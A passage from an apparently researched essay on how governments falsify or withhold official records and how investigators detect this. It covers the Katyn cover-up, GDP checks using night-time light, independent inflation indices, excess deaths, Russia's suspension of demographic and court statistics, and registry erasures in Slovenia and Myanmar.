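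Germany announced the discovery of the Katyn graves in April 1943, and Moscow blamed the Germans two days later. After the Red Army retook the area that September, Soviet security officers spent about three months preparing evidence. According to *The Katyn Lie* (Wasilewski, 2020), they forged documents from late 1940 and early 1941 and planted them beside the bodies to make it appear that the prisoners had still been alive after the spring of 1940. They threatened local witnesses with charges of collaboration and isolated those who refused to cooperate. By the time the government appointed a commission under the scientist Nikolai Burdenko, on 12 January 1944, the officers had drafted its conclusions. Ten days later, in front of foreign journalists, a key witness withdrew his earlier testimony. The Soviet Special Commission (1944) then reported that the Germans had shot the Poles in the autumn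 of 1941.

Soviet prosecutors submitted this report at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders and objected to hearing witnesses. The judges heard three witnesses from each side, and their judgment did not mention Katyn. In 1952 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives blamed the NKVD, based on evidence from outside Soviet control. The false version remained official in Moscow, and in 1972 the Politburo told the Soviet ambassador in London to claim that the Nuremberg court had convicted Germans of the killings.

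On 3 March 1959 Aleksandr Shelepin, the head of the KGB, proposed to Khrushchev that they destroy the files on all 21,857 Katyn victims. He wrote that an accident might expose the operation and that the 1944 investigation had already confirmed the official story. He suggested keeping the minutes that sentenced the prisoners and the papers on their execution, even though these incriminate the state more directly than the personal files. It is unclear whether the files were destroyed. Gregory writes in *Scurrilous Provocation*, a study based on the party's own Katyn file, that the leadership did not adopt the proposal. But the European Court refers to "the remaining documents", which implies that someone destroyed the others.

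The Politburo's order went into a special file, "package no. 1", which only the party leader was allowed to open. Soviet historians established guilt without it. By February 1990 they had found Beria's instructions to his deputy, daily records of prisoner transports, bans on prisoners' mail and lists of men "departing" from the camps. The operation was so large that too many offices held records of it for locking away one file to conceal it. The chief prosecutor warned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that nobody would go on believing the archives contained nothing.

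On 13 April 1990 Gorbachev gave Poland a set of documents, and the state news agency blamed Beria and his subordinates without mentioning Stalin or the Politburo. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, disclosed the order in October 1992, and the state archives put package no. 1 online in 2010.

The disclosures came too late for a trial. Russian military prosecutors closed their investigation in 2004, apparently because the suspects had died. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Janowiec v. Russia*, the authorities classified a fifth of the case record as top secret, along with their reasons for closing the investigation.

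## False economic and health statistics and how they are detected

Investigators test an official statistic by comparing it with a second measurement that the government does not control. They often can't look for the true figure, as David King looked for the originals of retouched photographs, because the government may never have worked it out. They can, for example, check a country's reported exports against the imports its trading partners report from it. The second measurement can be rough, but it has to rise and fall with the true quantity, and investigators need to know how closely.

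*Governments manipulate official Statistics* (Briviba, Frey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes four ways of producing a false figure. Officials can publish a number they know to be wrong, guess a number they do not know, switch to a method that gives a more convenient result, or interfere with the data before the statisticians get it. Comparing a figure with other data can reveal a falsehood produced in any of these ways, but it seldom shows which one officials used or whether they meant to deceive. Evidence of intent usually has to come from documents or witnesses. In East Germany, for instance, a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee directly ordered officials to falsify data on foreign trade, construction and crime, according to *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019).

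### Economic growth and night-time light

Governments can be tempted to falsify gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, because it affects how people judge them and nobody can observe it directly. But economic growth usually makes a country brighter at night, and satellites record the light. In the older US military data, which begin in 1992, each cell of about one square kilometre has a brightness value from 0 to 63. Researchers average these values across a country for each year.

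In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the economist Luis Martinez (2022) tested whether autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in this light. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measures regime type with ratings from Freedom House, a US organization that scores political rights and civil liberties.

An earlier draft, Martinez (2017), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, sets out the main regression, which in simplified form is:

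ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × ln(light) × autocracy + country effects + year effects

Because GDP and light are in logarithms, *a* is an elasticity, the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1 per cent rise in light. If the freest countries have an autocracy score of zero, *a* is their elasticity. The country effects account for lasting differences between countries, such as latitude, and the year effects account for changes that affect all countries at once, such as a world recession or a change of satellite. The coefficient of interest is *c*, which measures how much the elasticity rises as a country becomes more autocratic. If no government lied, and light tracked growth equally well everywhere, *c* would be about zero.

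Martinez found that the elasticity of reported GDP to night-time light was clearly higher in autocracies than in democracies. A hypothetical example shows how this difference can be used to estimate exaggeration. Suppose light grows by 10 per cent in two countries. In the democracy the elasticity is 0.2, so reported GDP grows by 2 per cent. In the autocracy it is 0.27, so reported GDP grows by 2.7 per cent. If the democracy's figure is honest and the two economies really grew equally, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 0.07/0.2, or 35 per cent. Martinez estimated the same average exaggeration, and the Becker Friedman Institute uses the same two growth rates to illustrate it in its summary of the study.

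The difference looks small in one year but compounds. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for 21 years ends up 52 per cent larger, but if it reports 2.7 per cent a year, it appears to have grown by 75 per cent. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries in the official data for 1992 to 2013 were democracies, compared with ten after his correction. Whether China overstates its growth is disputed. Some studies Martinez cites in his draft found no manipulation there, or even that official figures understated growth.

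### Incentives and constraints

A higher elasticity in autocracies does not prove that they lie, since their economies might produce more GDP for each extra unit of light. Martinez therefore checked whether the gap between regimes widens when a government has more to gain from exaggerating, or less to stop it. In the draft, the gap is larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. It is also larger in countries with no elected legislature or no national constitutional court, and in those where the central bank does not control monetary policy.

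Foreign aid provides a sharper test. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, gives grants and low-interest loans to countries whose income is below a threshold, so a government just below it has a reason not to look richer. Among countries that were initially eligible, the gap appeared only after their income passed the threshold and they lost access to further aid. It is hard to see why the relation between light and real output would change at that point.

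Martinez also split GDP into its parts. Trading partners keep their own records of imports and exports, and household surveys give some check on private consumption, but figures for government spending and investment come largely from the government itself. The draft finds the gap only in government spending and investment, as one would expect if officials exaggerate where nobody can check them. But an autocracy could actually spend more on things that give off little light, such as weapons, so this pattern would be weaker evidence without the aid test.

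### Other explanations for the gap

Magee and Doces (2015), in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, had already compared night-time light with the growth figures that governments report to the World Bank. They estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. A 35 per cent exaggeration falls within that range when true growth is between about 1.4 and 4.3 per cent, so the two results are compatible for most ordinary years. They differ for a stagnant economy, where a 35 per cent exaggeration would add nothing to reported growth but Magee and Doces's estimate would still add at least half a percentage point.

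Their method tests whether dictatorships report more growth than democracies after allowing for growth in light. Martinez objected that this could happen without lying, for example if dictatorships extend electricity to their citizens at a different rate as incomes rise. His regression allows for such differences and measures only how reported GDP responds to light.

Chan and colleagues think both studies assume too much. The relation between light and GDP depends on cloud cover, urbanization and electricity habits, so they estimate a separate elasticity for each country and count only the remainder as manipulation. This gives markedly lower estimates, but it probably removes some real falsification too. If a government inflates its growth by the same proportion every year, its estimated elasticity will be higher by that proportion, and the method will count the falsification as an ordinary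 difference between countries.

They also looked at whether exaggeration helps a government. In democracies, a 1 per cent overstatement of growth was followed by a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of people who intended to vote for the incumbent. They found no such pattern in autocracies. The pattern in democracies may not be evidence that false statistics help rulers keep power, because some real growth produces little light, and voters would reward a government for that too.

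Martinez tested several of the more obvious alternative explanations. The gap remained after allowing for the mix of industries, urbanization, access to electricity, income and the competence of statistical offices. It also remained after allowing for changes of satellite, or for top-coding, where a city already at the maximum brightness value cannot register further growth. These last two checks matter because the older satellites were crude. Regan (2025) describes a corrected series for 1992 to 2023 that predicts local development in poor countries better than the raw data do. Rerunning Martinez's regression on it would be a useful check.

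More generally, *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the elasticity between night-time light and GDP changes with the size of the area studied, the period, the satellite and whether the area is urban. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP grows. Newer satellites pass over at about 1.30 in the morning and miss most evening activity. In an earlier experiment, researchers lit dark wilderness with banks of 1,000-watt lamps, and the older satellites detected them on only half the nights. When Gibson and colleagues reran an influential 2012 study, light explained about 21 per cent of the variation in GDP within countries over time, compared with the 77 per cent originally reported.

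They criticize researchers who take an elasticity from one setting and apply it in another. Martinez does something similar when he uses democracies as the benchmark for autocracies. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) likewise warns against applying the relation mechanically to poor, agricultural or informal economies, which many autocracies have. But imprecise measurement alone would not make the gap widen when a country loses its aid. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average is therefore fairly strong, though the 35 per cent figure is much less certain. A measure this noisy cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

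Briviba and colleagues used data from the newer satellites for 195 countries from 2013 to 2019 and found that apparent over-reporting was again lower in more democratic countries. They found no effect of press freedom, or of an independent statistical office, which they could measure only in Africa. Their results deserve less weight than Martinez's because the study compares levels of GDP and light. The largest gaps they report are around 3 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean official GDP was about 20 times the level predicted from light. No government exaggerates that much, so most of the gap must reflect real differences between economies. Briviba and colleagues also warn against reading their correlations as causes.

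Researchers also apply the comparison within countries. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares a city's rank by reported GDP with its rank by light, as a check on its main measure. A city that ranks much higher for GDP than for light may be inflating its figures. Using ranks avoids assuming an exact elasticity, but it can't detect exaggeration if every city exaggerates by the same proportion, because the ranks stay the same.

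### Consumer prices in Argentina and Turkey

Inflation is easier to check than GDP because shops have to show their prices to customers. An independent researcher can write a program that records the price of each product on retailers' websites every day. The researcher then averages the changes in each product's price, giving more weight to products on which households spend more. In a 2013 study, the economist Alberto Cavallo used online prices in this way to expose the manipulation of Argentina's official inflation figures. Martinez considers that study the most closely related to his own.

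In 2011 Argentina's national statistics institute reported inflation of around 10 per cent, while independent sources put it at at least 25 per cent, according to Chan and colleagues. After three years at those rates, the official index would have risen by 33 per cent and prices in the shops by 95 per cent. A wage or pension that followed the official index would have lost about a third of its purchasing power.

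A false price index can also distort other statistics. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing inflation from the growth of output in current prices. If output in current prices rises by 30 per cent and inflation is 25 per cent, real growth is 4 per cent, but an official inflation rate of 10 per cent makes it appear to be 18 per cent. The actual calculation uses many separate price indices, so the effect would normally be smaller. Ariel Coremberg, an economist who recalculated Argentina's GDP, found that the official figures were too high and doubted the country's claim to the fastest growth in South America.

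In Turkey, a group of researchers estimated inflation at 160 per cent in late June 2022, about double the official rate of 79 per cent. Briviba and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that seven out of ten Turks surveyed believed the group's figures rather than the government's. The survey shows that people distrusted the official rate, but not which estimate was closer to the truth. To judge that, outsiders need to see which products each side priced and how it weighted them. Online prices leave out much of what people pay for, such as many rents and services, so an honest independent index can differ from an honest official one by a few points, but it should not differ by 80.

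People who buy food every week are hard to deceive about its price. Argentine households apparently adjusted for bias in the official inflation figures, according to research that Martinez cites. People have no comparable experience of GDP, which may be why a moderate exaggeration of growth can last longer. But Martinez said in the interview that a catastrophe is hard to hide, and gave the example of Venezuela, where people could see for themselves that the economy was in crisis.

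Governments can interfere with independent price researchers more easily than with satellites, because many of these researchers live under the government they contradict. The government can fine or prosecute them, or press retailers to block the programs that collect prices from their websites. Researchers abroad are safer and can still read the websites, but they can't check prices in street markets.

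### Excess deaths

During an epidemic, officials can reduce the reported toll without hiding a single death by attributing deaths to other causes. Excess mortality gets round this, because it ignores the recorded cause. It is the number of deaths above what one would expect from earlier years:

excess deaths = deaths from all causes − expected deaths

Suppose a region records 10,400, 10,300, 10,200, 10,100 and 10,000 deaths in five successive years. In the sixth year, 12,400 people die during an epidemic, but officials attribute only 500 deaths to the disease. Compared with the five-year average of 10,200, there are 2,200 excess deaths. But deaths had been falling by 100 a year, so 9,900 is a better estimate of the deaths expected without the epidemic, which raises the excess to 2,500. The official toll is less than a quarter of either figure.

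The choice of baseline changed the estimate by 300 deaths here, so a small excess proves little. A large excess can also have honest explanations. Some patients die untested, and others die of heart attacks because the hospitals are full. Rules for recording causes of death also differ, and a doctor may have to choose between the virus and a cancer the patient already had. Excess deaths can also understate the epidemic's toll if a lockdown prevents road deaths.

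Undercounting of Covid-19 deaths in Russia can be detected by comparing the deaths that officials attributed to the virus with the rise in deaths from all causes. Total deaths are harder to falsify than causes of death, because families need a death certificate to bury a relative or claim an inheritance, and a local office has to register each death. But both figures come from the state, so the method depends on one part of the government continuing to publish what another part would rather hide. Russia has since withdrawn some of its official data from the public.

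An investigator can compare regions to distinguish deliberate undercounting from confusion. If two neighbouring regions have similar excess deaths and similar testing, but one attributes most of those deaths to the virus and the other almost none, the second region's figures are suspect. If deaths recorded as "pneumonia" rise and fall in the same weeks as the epidemic, doctors or their superiors have probably misclassified many of its victims.

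### Counts that vary too little

Some false figures can be detected without a second source because they vary too little from day to day. If deaths occur independently at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A region that averages 100 deaths a day should therefore have a standard deviation of about 10, and counts of 88 or 113 should be common. Daily counts in real epidemics normally vary more than this, because infections come in clusters and offices register fewer deaths at weekends.

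Suppose the region reports daily deaths of 98, 101, 99, 100, 102, 97 and 103 over one week. The mean is 100, but the variance is only 4.7, about a twentieth of what it should be. Chance would produce a week this smooth about four times in 10,000. Someone who invents numbers tends to write down figures close to the last one, because a jump would invite questions.

In a 2016 study of performance data in Russia, summarized by Briviba and colleagues, Alexander Kalgin found two types of officials who manipulated their figures. Some inflated them to look better. Others were more cautious and kept the variation especially low to avoid attracting attention.

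Smooth counts can have an innocent cause, such as a laboratory that can confirm only 100 cases a day or an office that publishes a weekly average. The test works best against careless officials, because anyone who understands it can defeat it by using a computer to add realistic random variation to a false series in seconds.

Another internal test uses Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many kinds of data that span several orders of magnitude. The expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Two studies cited by Briviba and colleagues found that Covid-19 case counts reported by less democratic countries were more likely to show signs of manipulation under this test. A third found the same for less developed countries. Because many countries are both, it is hard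 to tell whether these results reflect dishonest governments or weak statistical offices.

### The Soviet census of 1937

The Soviet census of 1937 was an honest count, and it found 162 million people when Stalin had claimed 168 million. A census can expose a ruler who has caused many deaths, because the people who died, and the children who were not born as a result, are missing from the total. Stalin suppressed the results and had census officials arrested. The state shot some of them and sent others to Siberia.

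The officials who ran a second census in 1939 knew what had happened to those who ran the first. Their census gave a population of 171 million. To reach that figure from 162 million in two years, the population would have had to grow by about 2.7 per cent a year. Demographers can test such a claim because the change in a population must equal births minus deaths, plus net migration. If migration was negligible, the registers for those two years should show about nine million more births than deaths. This check works only if the same government has not also altered the registers.

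Punishing honest statisticians also misleads the ruler. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials were afraid to say that they could not meet Mao Zedong's demands for more grain, so they invented harvests. Their superiors exaggerated the figures further, and the 1958 grain harvest reported to the top was 50 per cent higher than the actual one. The government relied on these figures to sell millions of tons of rice abroad, and around 30 million people died in the famine that followed, according to Chan and colleagues.

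### If the second source closes

Foreign satellites are outsiders' main check on the parts of GDP that only the state measures, and a government cannot switch off another country's satellites. Without them, outsiders could still detect false trade figures by comparing them with trading partners' records, but public investment that never took place would be much harder to find.

Without independent price collection, shoppers would probably not notice if the official inflation rate were three percentage points too low each year, though they would notice if prices doubled. Over ten years, that understatement could cut the real value of an indexed pension by about a quarter.

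Once a government stops publishing total deaths, outsiders cannot calculate excess deaths, so they cannot tell an accurate official toll from one that is a fifth of the true figure. Relatives still know who died, and burial records or satellite images of cemeteries may show that deaths rose, but these sources rarely give a national total. Officials can disable the variance test with even less interference, by replacing daily counts with a single monthly figure.

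A suppressed census can leave the longest gap, because nobody can later count the people who were alive at the time. If the original forms survive in an archive, a later government can add them up again. Otherwise demographers have to work backwards from the next reliable census, and they cannot tell from the totals alone how many of the missing people died, emigrated or were never born.

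## Laws that leave the state as the only source of data

Outsiders can check an official figure only if someone beyond the government's control may collect a second one and publish it. A government can use the law to prevent this in four ways:

- it can require a licence for surveys, so that officials approve the questions before anyone asks them;
- it can punish people who publish figures that contradict its own;
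- it can suspend its own statistics, which outsiders need even when they distrust them;
- it can give independent pollsters and researchers a legal status that makes their work risky or impossible.

Refusing to license a survey does the most lasting damage, because nobody ever collects the data. A researcher who is afraid to publish may still keep the figures, and a government usually keeps statistics it has stopped publishing in its own files.

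Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has controlled data mostly by suspending its publication, and has backed this with penalties and with restrictions on individual researchers and news organizations. China also stopped publishing youth unemployment figures when they spiked in 2023, according to Semafor's *Russia blocks online access to criminal records* (2026).

### A power to suspend any official statistic

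Russia's 2007 statistics law, *Об официальном статистическом учете и системе государственной статистики в Российской Федерации*, makes official figures public unless another federal law restricts access to them. That exception covered, for example, bank, tax and medical secrets, according to Interfax's *Russia might enshrine govt's right to stop publication of statistics in law*. On 28 February 2023 an amendment added a much wider exception. When the government revises its plan of statistical work, it may now set special rules for access to statistical information, "including as regards temporary suspension of its presentation and dissemination", in Interfax's translation.

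The plan lists which agency compiles which statistics, how often and in what detail. It includes the census, GDP, industrial output and food consumption, so the government can suspend practically any official series by revising the plan. The clause doesn't limit how long "temporary" may last, or require the government to give a reason or let a court review the decision. It meets only the first of the three conditions that Orentlicher's updated principles set for keeping an archive secret, which is a basis in law.

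Another part of the same article requires statisticians to continue supplying the president, parliament and government with official statistics, free of charge. The country's leaders can therefore keep the figures they need while the public loses them. This avoids some of the damage Stalin did to his own supply of information when he punished the people who ran the 1937 census. But without the figures, outside economists and demographers cannot point out the statisticians' mistakes.

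A group of deputies added the clause on suspending publication of official statistics to a government bill at its second reading, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s lower house passes bill to allow government to hide official statistics* (2023). The government had proposed the bill to set special rules for collecting statistics in four annexed regions of Ukraine, where respondents could go on submitting data on paper until 2026. Agencies were already withholding data before the clause was added. The customs service, for example, stopped publishing import and export data in April 2022, ten months earlier.

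### Temporary closures

The government soon used its new power on oil and gas, which generate over 20 per cent of Russia's GDP. On 26 April 2023 it decided to stop reporting output until 1 April 2024, according to OSW (2023), a Polish research institute. Shortly before that date it extended the suspension by a year. TASS's *Russia extends suspension of oil statistics publications until April 2025* (2024) adds that the prime minister and his deputies can make exceptions. They could therefore release only favourable figures, and outsiders would not have the rest of the series for comparison. OSW warned that restricted access gives the government more ways to present Russia as immune to sanctions.

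By the summer of 2025 the closures had spread well beyond energy and trade. Russian Life's *Vanishing Numbers in Russia* (2025) reports that To Be Precise, a Russian data project, counted 140 datasets that federal agencies had removed that year and at least 425 indicators that they had stopped updating. The project later examined ten statistical compilations published at the end of 2025 and found that Rosstat, the federal statistics service, had cut or removed 168 tables, more than 100 of them on demography. Another 115 indicators in the government's statistical database had not been updated since the summer. The two counts use different units and may overlap, so adding them would be misleading.

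The Latvian news site bb.lv lists some of what disappeared:

- household spending on food and utilities, and ownership of durable goods such as mobile phones;
- the number of civil servants;
- the pay of doctors, teachers and researchers;
- the number of people receiving state support and how much they get, including payments to war veterans;
- juvenile crime, and the total number of convicts in penal colonies.

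The loss of the household survey also weakens independent checks on inflation. Without current spending data, researchers who collect online prices have to weight them using old data or guesses, and the government can then dismiss any disagreement with the official rate as an error in the weights.

### Births, deaths and population

Russia closed its demographic statistics in stages. Rosstat stopped publishing deaths by age and region in March 2022 and causes of death in 2024, according to the demographer Alexei Raksha, quoted in Pravda's *Rusi vymierajú. Kremeľ však najhoršiu pôrodnosť za dve storočia tají*. In the spring of 2025 it dropped the monthly regional figures, leaving only one of the five tables in its monthly report, which gave running totals for births, deaths, marriages and divorces since January. The report for May 2025 had no section on demography. Demographers working in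 Russia could get the data only for official use and had to sign for them personally, according to 24 Канал's *У Росії засекретили дані про народжуваність і смертність*.

Rosstat then had to withhold other figures from which readers could work out the ones it had closed. Its last population total is for January 2025. In 2026 it still published the share of people below the poverty line, 7.5 per cent for the first half of the year, but no longer their number. Dividing the number by the share gives the population. The Moscow Times' *Правительство ограничило данные о количестве россиян за чертой бедности* (2026) applies this method to earlier figures. In the last quarter of 2025, 7 million people, or 4.8 per cent, were poor, which implies a population of 145.8 million. The figures for the whole year, 9.7 million and 6.7 per cent, imply 144.8 million.

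Those results are too rough to reveal much. A share that rounds to 4.8 per cent may be anywhere between 4.75 and 4.85, which alone changes the population estimate by about three million people, while Rosstat had forecast a fall of only 472,500 in 2025. Even so, one of Rosstat's regional offices states that it has suspended indicators whose calculation uses the size of the population. Withholding one basic figure can therefore make dozens of harmless ones unavailable too.

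Regional governments kept publishing some of the same information in their maternal and child health programmes. These documents give the number of deliveries, infant and maternal deaths, the share of births by caesarean section and the condition of maternity hospitals. In November and December 2026, at least seven regions restricted the sections with data and analysis, according to BBC News Russian reporting summarized in Meduza's *Russian births hit their lowest point in nearly 200 years* (2026). Several, including Krasnodar and Volgograd, marked those sections "for official use only". Nizhny Novgorod replaced seven tables with a note that the federal government had decided not to disclose demographic data, according to UA.News' *At least seven Russian regions restrict access to birth data*. At least five of the regions had published this material a year earlier.

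Patients lose a means of judging their hospitals. After nine newborns died in a maternity hospital in Novokuznetsk over the New Year holidays, journalists in Tyumen asked for their own region's infant death figures. The latest public figures were 66 deaths in 2023 and 51 in 2024. The regional health department told them it had no data of its own and sent them to Rosstat, the federal statistics agency, which replied that the government had temporarily closed access to the data, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Данные о младенческой смертности в Тюмени закрыты решением правительства*.

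### The court statistics

The Judicial Department of Russia's Supreme Court used to publish figures every six months on how many people the courts had convicted under each article of the criminal code, who they were and what sentences they received. Journalists and human rights groups used these figures to track political prosecutions. The department missed its 20 April 2026 deadline for publishing the 2025 figures. The next day the outlet Verstka found that the department had also taken down the statistics for all previous years, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Judicial Department removes conviction statistics from its website*.

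The "20 years" in headlines about Russia's court statistics refers to the years the data cover, from 2005 onwards, not to the length of the complete closure, which was much shorter. Saved copies of the website show that the tables for 2005 to 2021 were back by 29 June, about ten weeks after they disappeared, according to The Insider's *Судебный департамент при Верховном суде вернул статистику на свой сайт*. The figures for the first half of 2025 also returned.

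The full report for 2025 came out on 2 October, more than five months late and with some rows greyed out. The department had removed the whole chapter on crimes against the state, which includes treason and sabotage. It also withheld figures on crimes by soldiers, judges, prosecutors, police and prison staff, and on fines for "discrediting" the army, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия засекретила данные о политзаключенных и преступлениях силовиков* (2026). The report also omits the number of court applications to declare someone dead or missing. Courts had considered about 17,500 of them a year earlier, according to Кравцев's *Война может больно ударить по Кремлю*.

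Less sensitive totals still appear. In the first half of 2026 Russian courts convicted 161,100 men and 41,600 women, according to Kommersant's *Число осужденных мужчин снизилось на 50% за десять лет* (2026). Military courts convicted 9,700 men, 41 per cent more than a year earlier. If the detailed tables for 2026 have the same gaps as those for 2025, readers can see this increase but not which crimes by soldiers account for it.

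While the tables were offline, the state news agency TASS, citing the Supreme Court, reported that courts had convicted 262 people of treason, espionage and secret cooperation with foreigners in 2025. Rozanskij points out in *Moscow blocks access to court statistics* that this was a record, almost 50 per cent above the year before. The government evidently did not want to hide every sign of repression, and a record number of convicted traitors may have suited it. But without the tables, nobody could look at that number alongside the sentences or the defendants' ages.

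The Supreme Court's change of chairman may have mattered as much as any law. The new chairman, Igor Krasnov, was a former prosecutor general, and the prosecutor general's office had already stopped publishing crime statistics in 2023. In The Insider's *Russian Supreme Court removes judicial statistics from its website*, the political scientist Mikhail Komin suggested that Krasnov might want to change the forms, for instance to limit what they showed about military courts, but thought that abolishing the statistics would be too radical. The October report broadly supports his view, though he was guessing at Krasnov's intentions.

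The political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann, quoted in the same article, explains why the number of missing rows understates the loss. Many crimes never reach a court, so researchers combined court figures with police reports, prison data and surveys that asked people whether they had been victims. The police and the prison service have since stopped publishing detailed data. Court statistics alone cannot show whether fewer convictions mean less crime or fewer investigations.

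### The official reasons

Russian agencies have given several explanations. The customs service said it wanted to avoid "incorrect estimates and speculation". The Judicial Department said it was revising its rules on publication. In December 2022, the government extended companies' right to withhold their accounts, citing the risk that "unfriendly" countries imposing sanctions would use the information, according to the Russian government's *Правительство продлило действие нормы, позволяющей компаниям не раскрывать консолидированную финансовую отчётность* (2022).

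Wartime security is a serious argument for some of these closures. Russia closed its statistics on petrol and diesel output in 2024, after Ukrainian drone attacks, and detailed figures would help an attacker see which strikes had worked. *Russia highlights its problems by classifying data* (Texty.org.ua and the Ukrainian armed forces' StratCom, 2026) reports a further data blackout on refinery operations and fuel logistics in late September 2026. StratCom belongs to a party to the war and treats secrecy as a sign of weakness, but Ukraine's interest in hitting refineries gives Russia a reason to hide the figures.

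Figures on deaths by age and region could also help an enemy estimate military losses, although Russians need them to judge the war's toll. Withholding birth figures is harder to justify. A demographer could calculate deaths from births, net migration and the change in population, but Rosstat has already stopped updating the population total. The number of babies born in Krasnodar and the share delivered by caesarean don't help anyone estimate losses at the front.

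Officials seem more likely to have closed the data out of embarrassment. Vladimir Putin promised in 2018 to halt the population's decline within six years, but deaths exceeded births by 596,200 in 2024. Raksha estimates that average daily births in March 2025 were the lowest since regular records began nearly 200 years earlier. No document published so far shows that this was the officials' reason.

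### Penalties and private counts

Private researchers have replaced some of the missing figures. By 21 September 2026 the BBC and the Russian outlet Mediazona had identified by name almost 259,000 Russians killed in the war. A separate calculation based on inheritance cases puts the number at about 352,000. These counts depend partly on other official records, and the state has been closing some of those too. In 2025 courts began removing information about lawsuits to have people declared dead or missing, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access*.

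People who publish such work also face legal risks. Article 207.3 of the criminal code punishes spreading "fakes" about the army, and a casualty estimate far above the official one could plausibly fall under it. Courts convicted 90 people under the article in 2025, a figure that the Judicial Department kept in its report while removing most other politically sensitive ones. The authorities named Raksha a "foreign agent" after he drew attention to the closure of demographic data. The order of events suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. The authorities also named The Moscow Times a "foreign agent" and later declared it an "undesirable" organization, which exposes its staff to criminal prosecution for their work.

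Much of the reporting on Russia's closures therefore comes from outlets that the state treats as hostile. But anyone with a saved copy of last year's tables can easily check their central claims by seeing which rows are missing from this year's.

The human rights project First Department keeps its own count of treason and espionage verdicts. It found 458 in 2025 and at least 459 in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Insider's *Суды обновили рекорд по количеству приговоров за «госизмену» и «шпионаж»* (2026). The 2025 total is far above the 262 convictions that TASS reported, but it also includes verdicts for helping the enemy, and the two counts may treat appeals differently. First Department's founder, the lawyer Ivan Pavlov, had earlier complained that official figures since 2022 were lower than the number of cases his team could find in open sources. The chapter that the Judicial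 Department removed might have shown how much of the gap came from differences in counting.

Individual courts still post some information about their own cases, but only the state can collect complete data from all of the more than two thousand courts. The courts are also disclosing less. In the first quarter of 2026 they concealed the defendant's identity in 72.8 per cent of the cases First Department follows, and by the third quarter they did so in 82.3 per cent.

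## Registries that decide who is a citizen and who owns property

A woman whose name disappears from the population register can lose the right to vote, work, travel, inherit or sue, even if all her neighbors know who she is. An older edition was enough to prove that Soviet editors had cut Trotsky out of a history book, but an old birth certificate is less use to her, because officials, employers and banks act on what the register currently contains. Only an official or a court can restore the entry, and either may ask for identity papers she can no longer get.

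### Slovenia's "erased"

Slovenia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991. About 200,000 of its two million residents were citizens of other Yugoslav republics, and a new law gave them six months to apply for Slovenian citizenship. Some 171,000 applied and received it. On 26 February 1992 municipal officials removed those who had not applied, or whose applications had failed, from the Register of Permanent Residents. These people became known as the "erased". According to the government, officials moved them to a register of foreigners without residence permits.

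According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia* (2012), Slovenia's interior ministry used unpublished circulars to direct the deletion of people from the register of permanent residents. One circular told municipalities to keep these people's identity papers and destroy their passports. The government said it had publicized the new law, but the applicants said nobody had notified them of the deletion. Mustafa Kurić, a shoemaker who had moved to Slovenia at the age of twenty, lost most of his papers in a house fire in 1993 and learned that he was no longer on the register when he asked for new ones.

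Many of the erased had trouble keeping their jobs and driving licences or getting their pensions. They could not travel abroad because they had no valid documents to return with. Foreigners from outside Yugoslavia, by contrast, kept their residence permits. The state did not know how many people it had erased. Its figure in 2002 was 18,305, but a new count in 2009, after the ministry upgraded its computers, found 25,671.

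Slovenia's Constitutional Court ruled in 1999 that the deletions had no legal basis, and in 2003 it ordered the ministry to backdate residence permits to the day of the erasure. In a 2004 referendum with turnout under a third, 95 per cent of voters rejected a law to carry this out. The ministry issued about 4,000 backdated permits anyway, then stopped until a new government took over. In January 2009 more than half of the erased still had no legal status in Slovenia, and officials did not know where they lived.

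Parliament passed a lasting remedy in 2010, eighteen years after the deletions, and Parliament's president apologized. The government submitted to the European Court some thirty judgments by Slovenian courts, all dismissing claims for compensation, mostly because they were filed too late. In 2012 the European Court held, in *Kuric And Others v Slovenia*, that the erasure had interfered with private and family life in a way that was not "in accordance with the law". It gave Slovenia a year to set up a compensation scheme, according to the Court's press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Kuric* (2012). A further judgment, *Kuric And Others v Slovenia* of 2014, awarded the applicants money for their financial losses.

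Slovenia had free elections and independent courts, and no ruler was trying to stay in power. The elections sometimes delayed the remedy that the courts had ordered.

### The Rohingya in Myanmar

Over decades, Myanmar's governments turned the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State, from citizens into people with almost no valid papers. Cheesman (2015), in *Problems with Facts about Rohingya Statelessness*, pointed out that the country's 1982 citizenship law has no section denying the Rohingya citizenship and does not mention 135 ethnic groups, although journalists and scholars often write that it stripped the Rohingya of citizenship by recognizing 135 other groups.

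The exclusion depended largely on how officials applied the law. According to BHRN's *NVC A barrier To Rohingya Repatriation* (2019), full rights go to members of ethnic groups that the authorities accept as resident before 1823, and the authorities reject evidence that the Rohingya were. Officials collected national registration cards from Rohingya and later issued temporary "white cards", which BHRN dates to 1991, though a paper by Australia's Department of Home Affairs gives 1995. In 2015 the government abolished the white cards, and people who handed them in got a paper receipt. One woman interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *An Open Prison without End* remembered living in her village without restrictions as a child, until new cards and restrictions arrived together after 1982.

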